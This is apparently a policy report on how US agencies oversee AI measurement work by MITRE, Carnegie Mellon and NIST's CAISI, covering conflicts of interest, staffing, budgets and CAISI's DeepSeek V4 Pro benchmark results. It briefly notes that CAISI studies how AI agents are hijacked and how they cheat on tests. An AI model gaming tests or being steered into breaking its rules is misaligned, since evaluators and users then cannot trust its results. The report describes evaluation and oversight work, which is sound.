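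In 2013 NIST asked for a contractor that would maintain "in-depth institutional knowledge" of the center's programs to provide continuity. This duty could weaken NIST's position over time, because if federal employees leave and MITRE's staff stay, MITRE will know more than NIST about why past projects succeeded or failed. This is a mild form of the dependence that David Bell warned President Kennedy about in 1962.

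### Renewal and audits

By March 2025, NIST and the center's other users had committed about $233 million under the contract, which was 5 percent of its ceiling and averaged roughly $22 million a year. Orders from other agencies include one of $1.9 million for the Space Force, listed by HigherGov.

NIST renewed the contract for another five years in 2024, as MITRE (2024) announced that October. It had to carry out a comprehensive review first but did not have to publish the result.

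Independent audits have concentrated on other parts of NIST. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's list of reports on the *National Institute of Standards and Technology* includes several from 2020 to 2022 on NIST's manufacturing assistance program, working capital fund and pandemic relief money. None of those titles concerns the cybersecurity FFRDC. In February 2026 the office opened an *Evaluation of Cybersecurity and IT Contract Performance* (2026) to find out whether Commerce had paid only for services that met its contracts' terms. The office addressed its memorandum on the evaluation to the department's chief information officer and did not name the FFRDC, so the evaluation may not cover MITRE's work.

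NIST did less well in a related case, its National Vulnerability Database, in which contractors add severity scores and product details to reports of software flaws. The contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST had known for two years that it would need a new contractor but had no replacement ready, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, which cites the inspector general's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The backlog grew from 13,000 flaws that February to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

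That failure shows that an agency with deep expertise in a subject can meet the expertise condition and still manage its contractors badly. It does not show that NIST would misjudge MITRE's research, because nobody blamed the failure on a shortage of people who understood software flaws.

### MITRE and the vendors

The FFRDC rules forbid MITRE from using its position at the center to compete with private firms. MITRE (2026) describes itself as "chartered to work in the public interest, without commercial conflicts of interest." It licenses useful technology that its researchers develop to companies at low or no cost, and MITRE (2025) regards this as part of an FFRDC operator's job. Licensing keeps MITRE from selling products itself, but an exclusive license can still give one company an edge over others.

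NIST helps keep its cybersecurity projects open to competing vendors. Companies that want to join one send NIST a letter of interest, and in its *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Participant Letter(s) of Interest (LoI)* notice, the agency expected about 120 respondents. Participants contribute equipment, software and staff time. Because several vendors usually work on a project together, none of them can easily use it to promote its own products. However, the resulting guide leaves out the products of firms that don't take part.

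MITRE's description of itself excludes only "commercial" interests, and it has others. It works for many agencies, wants its methods to spread and depends on future orders. It also invites sponsors for its annual conference on ATT&CK, its public catalog of hackers' techniques. A security vendor that sponsored the conference and also supplied a product to a NIST project would be giving money to the organization helping to test that product. The amount would probably be small next to MITRE's federal income, and disclosure might be a sufficient remedy. But MITRE's non-profit status alone would not rule out such a conflict.

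### Two AI centers under the 2014 contract

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced that it was investing $20 million in two "AI Economic Security Centers" that MITRE would operate. One focuses on manufacturing productivity and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both are meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and to get American industry to use them.

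Legally, the arrangement is two orders under the 2014 FFRDC contract, one for manufacturing (HigherGov, 2025) and one for critical infrastructure (HigherGov, 2025). In its announcement, NIST called it an award, an agreement and a partnership. Each order pays MITRE's costs plus a fixed fee. The table gives the terms that HigherGov listed in September 2025.

| | Manufacturing | Critical infrastructure |
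|---|---|---|
| Value | $9,895,000 | $9,885,000 |
| Start | September 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
| End | September 29, 2026 | October 29, 2026 |
| Place of work | McLean, Virginia | Rockville, Maryland |
| Estimated full-time staff | 52 | 52 |

Together the orders are worth nearly as much as the whole FFRDC had received in an average year. HigherGov lists both under "full and open competition" but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable." The label almost certainly refers to the 2014 competition, in which three organizations bid to run a cybersecurity center, so MITRE did not have to compete separately for the AI work.

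NIST saved a lot of time this way, since founding the cybersecurity FFRDC had taken 17 months and AI models change substantially in that time. It also got an operator it had worked with for 11 years. MITRE (2025) promised the centers access to its AI laboratory, its Federal AI Sandbox and its existing security tools. Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's cybersecurity division, told CyberScoop that the corporation was bringing "all of MITRE to bear" and wanted an exponential impact within three years (*NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*). A new operator could hardly have offered as much under a one-year order.

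Most of the people CyberScoop contacted also welcomed closer cooperation between government and industry. But Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said technologists too often build such centers for one another and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems.

### From cybersecurity to drone factories

Because the money comes through the FFRDC contract, MITRE owes NIST the same objectivity and freedom from conflicts of interest in the AI work as in the center's other work. The expertise condition, however, applies again only if NIST changes the center's basic purpose. A new task only has to fit the center's existing mission or special competency.

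The infrastructure order passes that test easily because defending power grids and hospitals against hackers is cybersecurity, whether or not the defender uses AI. Manufacturing productivity is harder to fit into a center that NIST founded to speed the adoption of "integrated cybersecurity tools and technologies." The title of the manufacturing order, "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services," puts productivity and cybersecurity together but doesn't show how they are related.

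NIST could argue that automated factories need protection from hackers and that MITRE's special competency extends to AI in general. The second argument is weak because the center's name specifies cybersecurity. If the manufacturing work changes the center's purpose, NIST should have met all ten founding conditions again, including public notice and enough expertise to judge the results. If it is only a new task, NIST can leave the question until the next comprehensive review, which is due before the current contract period ends in 2029. MITRE should have finished both projects long before 2029.

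### NIST's expertise in applied AI

NIST had AI specialists, as well as cybersecurity staff, before the contractor began work. NIST (2026) described the specialists' work in a briefing to its advisory committee on March 27, 2026. The Information Technology Laboratory tests generative AI and studies how to assess the effects of AI in use. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, built a copy of an office software suite to test whether attackers can hijack an agent, and published its first results in January 2025. Its staff also wrote a program that searches for the most effective attacks and have studied how agents cheat on tests.

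These skills are close to what a reviewer of MITRE's cyberdefense agents would need. An agent may do well on a test only because the attacks resemble ones it has already seen, and a CAISI evaluator would know to check for that. An agent may also catch every intruder but shut down half of a water plant's controls in the process. To detect that problem, NIST would need someone who knows how such plants work, either on its own staff or from another agency.

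Reviewing AI work in manufacturing requires a rarer combination of expertise, in both AI and factories. At a two-day NIST workshop (2026) in May, participants discussed standards for AI in manufacturing and for teams of people and machines. The workshop shows that NIST has an interest in the area and useful contacts, but not whether it has anyone with the time and authority to reject a poor report from MITRE.

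It is also unclear who that person would be. NIST named no reviewing office in its December announcement. In the March briefing, it described pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity without mentioning MITRE or naming anyone responsible for judging them. The contracting officer who collected comments on the FFRDC in 2013 also approved both AI orders, so NIST has plenty of purchasing experience, but managing a contract well is different from judging an AI agent. At the end of the briefing, NIST asked its advisers how it could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers," which suggests it wants more of them than it has.

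Abe promised "a true collaboration between NIST and MITRE." Close collaboration lets government staff see problems before they reach a polished report. It also means that NIST's best experts may help build the agents. They would then be judging their own project, and the FAR calls for evaluation that is objective as well as adequate. NIST could solve this cheaply by having CAISI or another group with no part in the project run the final tests.

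### New conflicts for MITRE

In cybersecurity, MITRE mostly helps other organizations use products they have made. It has a larger stake in the technology at the AI centers. NIST expects the centers to produce "technology evaluations and advancements," so MITRE may develop an agent and then measure how well it works. MITRE also plans to use its own tools, including ATT&CK and Caldera, a program that imitates attackers. This is a clear case of possible impaired objectivity, even if MITRE earns nothing from the result, because an engineer who has spent a year on an agent does not want to report that it fails.

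The drone project could create a conflict with MITRE's other work. The manufacturing center is to help produce drones for civilian and military use, and MITRE also supports the War Department and the intelligence agencies. If a military customer asked MITRE to compare drones from several makers, MITRE might have to judge one that its center had helped make. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and MITRE could decline to judge such a drone.

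Biased ground rules are a smaller danger. NIST wants the pilot projects to inform standards, and MITRE could favor standards built around its own methods. MITRE is not allowed to sell products in competition with industry, so it would gain influence and perhaps more government work, but no product sales. NIST already asks outside companies and standards bodies to comment on its drafts, which makes it harder for one organization to shape them.

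### The Genesis Mission

In August 2026 NIST gave the two centers a part in the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade using AI. More than 15 agencies had joined by then, with about $5 billion in research investments, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science and listed the two MITRE centers as its first contributions, but the memorandum did not make the department their sponsor.

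The manufacturing center aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. The infrastructure center is to develop agents that detect and repair cyberthreats very quickly. NIST called both projects "two-year sprints" and wants methods that other industries can copy.

To NIST's credit, outsiders can check a tenfold increase. But NIST's announcement did not give a starting figure or say whether the goal was for one factory, a group of partners or the whole industry. Output can also rise because a company buys more machines or hires more people. To show that AI caused the increase, someone would have to compare the factory with a similar one that did not use the new agents, or at least measure each step before and after the change. NIST is better placed than most agencies to insist on this, because measurement is its main business and the administration has asked it to measure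 how much AI raises productivity.

NIST gave no numerical target for the cyberdefense agents. A useful target would cover false alarms and failed repairs as well as speed.

There was little to evaluate in the first year. In March 2026, about six months after the manufacturing order began, NIST told its advisers that the manufacturing and cybersecurity pilots were still "being designed." By August the drone project had started. MITRE's newsletter that month described the centers' purpose and reported no results. The original orders ran out in September and October 2026, so the second year of each sprint depends on an extension or a new order.

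## Carnegie Mellon University as operator of AI measurement centers

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh measures AI for the US government under two sets of rules. It operates the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC of the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War). It also runs a much smaller center on campus that NIST set up with a $6 million award in 2024. Unlike MITRE, which exists mainly to run research centers for the government, Carnegie Mellon also teaches, does research with industry and employs professors who hold posts at AI companies. This work helps it understand AI better than most operators could, but also gives it more ways to acquire a conflict of interest.

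### Measuring soldiers' trust

The institute began work in 1985 and added an AI division in 2021. In 2023, it and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. At the time there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A soldier who trusts a drone too much may rely on it where it will fail, and one who trusts it too little may take a risk the drone could have taken.

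An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey carried out one of CaTE's projects, on armed drones and four-legged robots. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live fire. They wrote their own questionnaire because researchers had developed the existing ones mostly with civilians or inexperienced troops. In it, soldiers chose between AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

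The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to vary together, to check whether the questions about trust formed a sensible group. They used answers from three events with 67 participants, a small sample for this method, and found four groups. The first three concerned how well a device followed the mission plan, how dangerous or negligent it seemed, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what a measure of trust should show. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust," perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

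The live-fire event came closest to testing whether soldiers' trust was calibrated. Soldiers used drones in three groups, with a different level of success in each, so their trust should have differed too. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. One of the armed robots also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a practice round. At publication, Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analyzing the data, so the project had a large archive of surveys and recordings but no validated measure.

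The team deserves credit for reporting a failed questionnaire. Their difficulty matches the Department of Defense's assessment later that year. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises its test teams, warns that measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature."

The department renewed the institute's contract for five years from July 1, 2025, with a ceiling that Carnegie Mellon University put at $1.5 billion. HigherGov (2025) lists a reported award of $3.2 billion for the same contract, which the department awarded without competition. Neither figure is guaranteed income. The institute took in $148.8 million in grants and contracts in fiscal 2024, according to Higher Ed Dive, and cut 75 jobs later in 2025 because it could not absorb its costs.

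A long contract for the institute does not guarantee money for CaTE, because each project needs its own work plan agreed with a government customer. In 2025 the Army team expected future funding to pay for a full analysis of the soldiers' data. It is unclear whether the department was still funding CaTE at the end of 2026.

### The NIST center on campus

The campus center, the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), belongs to the university's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. Ramayya Krishnan, who was dean of the college at the time of the award, directs its research. AIMSEC mostly studies the AI system itself, while CaTE studies how people respond to a machine.

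HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* lists the work the university promised. The work includes a catalog of threats to large language models, a set of attacks for testing new models, and better measures of how well a model withstands attack in practical conditions. The researchers also planned techniques to stop models from memorizing confidential data, even if this made answers less exact.

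AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases. Researchers first define what the system is for and what data and model it needs. Next, they test the model on existing data to see whether it deserves further study. Technical and subject experts then try to make it fail. Finally, the researchers study its effects on real users. A model that answers a hospital's sample questions well could still fail in the last phase, for example because nurses are too busy to check its advice.

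AIMSEC's most concrete published result is in medicine. In August 2026 the center featured a framework by Krishnan and Rema Padman called Differential Reasoning Learning, which is meant to help small hospitals that cannot afford the largest models. AIMSEC reported that smaller models using the framework reached up to 86 percent of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. In that best case, if the large model got 80 percent of cases right, the smaller one would get about 69 percent right, which might not be good enough for a doctor to rely on. The framework is also more a way of improving models than of measuring them.

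In September 2026, AIMSEC released the Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox (MARS), an open-source test environment for running evaluations on different AI models. MARS is closer to what NIST paid for. Because the code is public, NIST or a skeptical developer can rerun a test and look for mistakes.

NIST's award had a two-year term that ended on October 1, 2026. HigherGov's record dates from the month the award began, so it would not show a later extension. AIMSEC has stayed active past the end date, publishing a policy memo on October 7 and holding a workshop on October 22 and 23. It may have received more time to spend the original money, which is common with research grants, or found other funds.

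### Separation on paper and on campus

The two centers belong to one university, but they answer to the government in different ways.

| | Software Engineering Institute | AIMSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Government funder | Defense Department | NIST |
| Type of award | FFRDC contract | Research grant |
| Term | July 2025 to mid-2030 | October 2024 to October 2026 |
| Place in the university | Separate institute | Heinz College, with faculty from across campus |
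| Main conflict rules | FAR and the sponsoring agreement | Grant rules and university policy |
| Must the government be able to judge the work? | Yes | No such condition |

A sponsoring agreement sets the institute's mission and scope in line with the FFRDC rules on separateness and conflicts of interest, and the Air Force enforces the agreement through the contract. Other government customers must also order research through Air Force contracts, so the sponsor can more easily see who else the institute works for.

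The Software Engineering Institute promises in *Work with Us* to do business with all customers "free from conflict of interest." It also offers companies that sponsor its research early access to results, which they can use to "gain an edge on competitors." Early access is harmless enough for a general programming method, but it would be a serious problem for an AI test because a developer could adjust its model to score well before its rivals knew what the test measured.

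The institute also has more freedom to compete than most FFRDCs. *235.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, a section of the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR (DFARS), lets it and two other research laboratories respond to certain government solicitations for research, demonstration and technology transfer. The institute could therefore use its privileged access to win other work.

The institute is also less separate from the campus in research than in administration. When NIST made its award, Carnegie Mellon University expected AIMSEC to coordinate with CaTE and the institute's team for AI security incidents. In 2025 Hoda Heidari, an AIMSEC professor, co-wrote a report on testing generative AI that the institute published in its technical series. Such cooperation probably improves the work, but it also means a professor's ties to an AI company could affect the institute, even though its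 accounts and management are separate.

AIMSEC has no comparable legal boundary. HigherGov lists the award as a grant, despite the word "cooperative" in the center's name, so conflicts fall under NIST's policy for grants. The university must disclose potential conflicts to NIST in writing, which requires finding them first. US research universities usually ask professors to report outside jobs, consulting and shareholdings, and then decide whether to allow them, attach conditions or forbid them.

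This system is better at detecting a professor's conflicts of interest than the university's own. If an AI company promised the university a large gift while AIMSEC was testing the company's model, the officials reviewing the conflict would work for the university receiving it. An outside reviewer, or a rule requiring NIST to approve such gifts in advance, would be a stronger safeguard.

### Ties to AI companies

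The federal government provided all $6 million of AIMSEC's original budget, which removes one source of pressure. But the risk of impaired objectivity depends on how much AI companies pay the whole university, because it might not want to upset a company that funds another department. AIMSEC's budget does not show that total.

Companies also take part in AIMSEC's work without funding it directly. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* describes the center as a place for NIST, university researchers and partners from government and industry to work together. Microsoft's research arm co-hosted the October 2026 workshop, which aimed to gather 120 people to define shared standards for evaluating AI agents. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in standards that its own products can meet easily. The guests included academics, officials and civil society groups, which makes it harder for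 one company to dominate, but this mix helps less if the hosts write the first draft of the standards.

Zico Kolter, who is on AIMSEC's faculty and heads the university's machine learning department, has the most visible outside post. In June 2025 he was on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Board members have a legal duty to act in their organization's interests. If AIMSEC compared OpenAI's models with a rival's, Kolter would need to stay out of the comparison. His recusal might not be enough if a junior member of his department ran the test, since department heads usually have some influence over careers there. A researcher from another university could run it instead.

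Kolter's seat was public, so anyone reading his research could take it into account. Consulting fees and small shareholdings are harder for outsiders to see. AIMSEC tells authors to acknowledge NIST and any other agency that paid for their work and to give the award number. Readers can then trace a paper's funding, but they would need a separate disclosure to learn about its authors' financial interests.

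The university can also have a stake in its own advice. In the October 2026 memo, Krishnan and two co-authors proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely. Verified findings would go to several places, including VINCE, a system for reporting software flaws run by the Software Engineering Institute. Carnegie Mellon would be a natural candidate to run a site, and its institute would gain a larger role. This resembles a biased-ground-rules conflict, although the memo is only a public proposal and the government could choose other operators. The authors may well be right that small organizations need such a network because they cannot afford testing.

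### Who in the Pentagon can judge the work

The Defense Department has more expertise for judging the institute's AI work than most agencies would. Its *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams technical guidance on planning and running tests of AI. Staff at the Army laboratory at Picatinny can design a trust questionnaire and recognize when one does not work.

The Picatinny team was part of CaTE, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office helped found it. Both know enough to evaluate the center but also have reasons to want it to succeed. The Defense Department could reduce this problem by asking an Army or Navy test team not involved in CaTE to repeat one of the center's studies.

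The department's main AI office is another possible judge. It became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted it to publish more about itself, as it had under its old name. Outsiders would need that information to assess whether it has the right specialists.

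Even good specialists need suitable tests. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. It argues that the Pentagon still needs many more tests designed for military decisions, which involve confusion, stress and an enemy who adapts. A Pentagon reviewer who relied on civilian benchmarks could approve an AI system that works well in an office but badly in combat.

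The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest claim to independence. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and the office does not depend on CaTE's success. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It does not formally review the institute's research, but it has the kind of experts who could tell whether CaTE's methods predict how soldiers and machines perform together.

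### The cut to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor staff support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

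Counts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Vacancies may explain the small gap between the 82 civilian staff and the 89 authorized positions. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a higher starting figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, also from GAO's review.

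The partial recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment program, whose skills are probably closest to those needed for AI, fell from 10 positions to five and then recovered to nine. The group that oversees land warfare fell from 19 to four and had five by January 2026. Ground troops are the main users of the drones and robots in CaTE's soldier study, so the office lost most of its capacity in the field where that study would be most useful.

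Critics objected within weeks. Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office* (2025). POGO, a watchdog group, pointed out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that contractors had long filled gaps in the staff's expertise, so the office was losing both its own experts and the contractors who filled in for them.

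GAO found in June 2026 that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more programs to cover, including some in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that weapons with undocumented flaws could now reach troops. Having lost most of their colleagues, they may be overstating the danger, but the loss of expertise had already happened. The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributed that drop to several factors.

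The end of contractor support also disrupted the staff's access to the office's test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs another FFRDC, managed the data. GAO raised the possibility that the department could run its own data store. The same precaution would make sense for AI tests, because officials cannot check an operator's conclusions if they lose access to the underlying results whenever a contract lapses.

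Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties and to pay for support from FFRDCs. Amy Henninger, who had worked at the office before, became its director on March 23, 2026. By June the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). On August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also asked for the analysis behind his order, which they said the department had still not provided in May.

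The department renewed the Software Engineering Institute's contract five weeks after Hegseth's order. The renewal did not depend on the test office, because the FAR lets the department draw on expertise from anywhere in government. The department must review the institute again before its current term ends in 2030. By then, the department will need people outside CaTE who can judge whether the center has produced a working measure of trust.

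## The Commerce Department's own AI testing center

When an agency pays MITRE or Carnegie Mellon to measure AI, the FAR lets it use experts from elsewhere in government to help judge the results. CAISI, a research unit of NIST whose own staff test advanced AI models, is the obvious place to find them. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it toward national security and foreign AI in June 2025.

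CAISI is part of the government, so the rules on contractors' organizational conflicts of interest do not apply to it. It can still lack the staff to do a review properly and come under pressure over its findings, and both problems grew in 2026.

### Six small teams

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruiting page last updated on September 30, 2026, describes six teams:

- Agent Security tries to hijack AI agents or trick them into breaking their rules, and writes guidance on protecting them.
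- Applied Systems measures how AI performs in real workplaces and checks whether existing tests are sound.
- Chem/Bio tests what models can do in chemistry and biology, including the design of molecules.
- Cyber tests how well models find and exploit software flaws.
- Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models, and tests some models with their developers before release.
- Partnerships manages agreements with companies and universities and works on voluntary standards.

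Applied Systems has the skills a sponsor most needs. Its staff ask whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether a good score predicts good performance in use, and whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce. A reviewer should ask the same questions about any contractor's report. The team also runs uplift studies, which measure how much AI raises people's productivity. NIST will need such a study to find out whether AI caused any increase in drone production at MITRE's manufacturing center.

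CAISI has started to write these methods down. NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to testing language models and agents. A related document on NIST's list of CAISI publications argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. In November 2026, NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on uplift studies, for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. An agency could require its contractors to follow the guides, which would make their reports easier for a small staff to check.

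*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, described CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But Transformer also found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by British government testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so this is weak evidence about its skill.

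No company pays for CAISI's tests, which removes the most obvious source of bias, but CAISI relies on developers to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. A developer that disliked its findings could stop, so CAISI has some reason to be lenient. Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, within a department whose purpose is to promote business. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department for that reason.

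### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best public evidence of CAISI's skill is its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on May 1, concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put the gap at about two months.

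CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated two as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train their models on the questions. One was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

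The table gives the share of tasks that four models solved on six of the nine benchmarks, along with CAISI's overall score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
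| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking, PortBench and puzzle tests, but was never more than seven points behind on the other six benchmarks. DeepSeek had left the three difficult tests out of its own report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not be accused of picking those on which the Chinese model did badly.

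CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method exam boards use. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability increases. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers, then put the abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

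GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, which scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, would succeed about 76 percent of the time. CAISI estimated how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was in time by plotting such scores for 35 models and seeing when American models had reached the same level.

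The testers used the settings DeepSeek recommended and first reproduced its published result on GPQA-Diamond, to make sure that a low score elsewhere would not simply be due to a faulty installation. They gave models the same software tools and computing limits. They compared the cost of DeepSeek's model with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, using only tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

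The eight-month figure is uncertain. The formula gives each model a single ability score, but DeepSeek's model was close to the best in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity, so the overall lag depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted all five subjects equally. The cybersecurity result came from only one benchmark, and CAISI ran only part of it and estimated the rest. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, because publishing the questions would let developers train on them. CAISI disclosed most of these limits and promised a fuller account of its methods.

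CAISI's handling of DeepSeek's claims is the part of this work that is useful to a government that buys AI testing. CAISI repeated a test to check one figure in a report by an organization with a stake in the result, and found that the choice of benchmarks had made the model look better. A NIST official could check an evaluation by MITRE of its own agent in the same way.

The Trump administration may have wanted to hear that China was behind, but the next assessment was less reassuring. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from the previous December overall, a gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, it matched a model released only four months before it. It also resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. Two reports are limited evidence, but a center writing to please its superiors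 would probably have played those findings down.

### What the budget pays for

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' technology projects. That gave it about $15 million to spend in each of those two years.

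The president requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The request included an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of advanced models, more work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. On November 8, an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. It is unclear whether Congress will approve the increase. Without it or another source of money, CAISI's budget will shrink by a third now that the two years covered by the loan are over.

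IFP estimated CAISI's needs by listing the jobs that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the center and working out the staff for each. It consulted people at AI evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies. A limited center costing $26 million a year could run basic tests of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little time to work with companies, foreign governments or intelligence agencies.

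An equipped $84 million center could do everything in the plan. IFP allocated $24.6 million of that to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and following the field, $10.2 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, computing and other costs.

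IFP's cost model makes it possible to turn any budget into a rough number of people. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and NIST's running costs bring this to about $350,000 per person. IFP adds 10 percent for other overhead, which makes $385,000. It then adds 10 percent of that amount for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing:

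$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $454,300

A $15 million budget would pay for 33 people at $454,300 each. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, so about 28 to 30 of the 33 would be technical staff, or around five for each of CAISI's teams. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill on CAISI, said at a House hearing in July that the center really needs close to $100 million a year. The table applies the same arithmetic to that figure and other budgets.

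| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Yearly appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped center | 185 |
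| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the real need | 220 |

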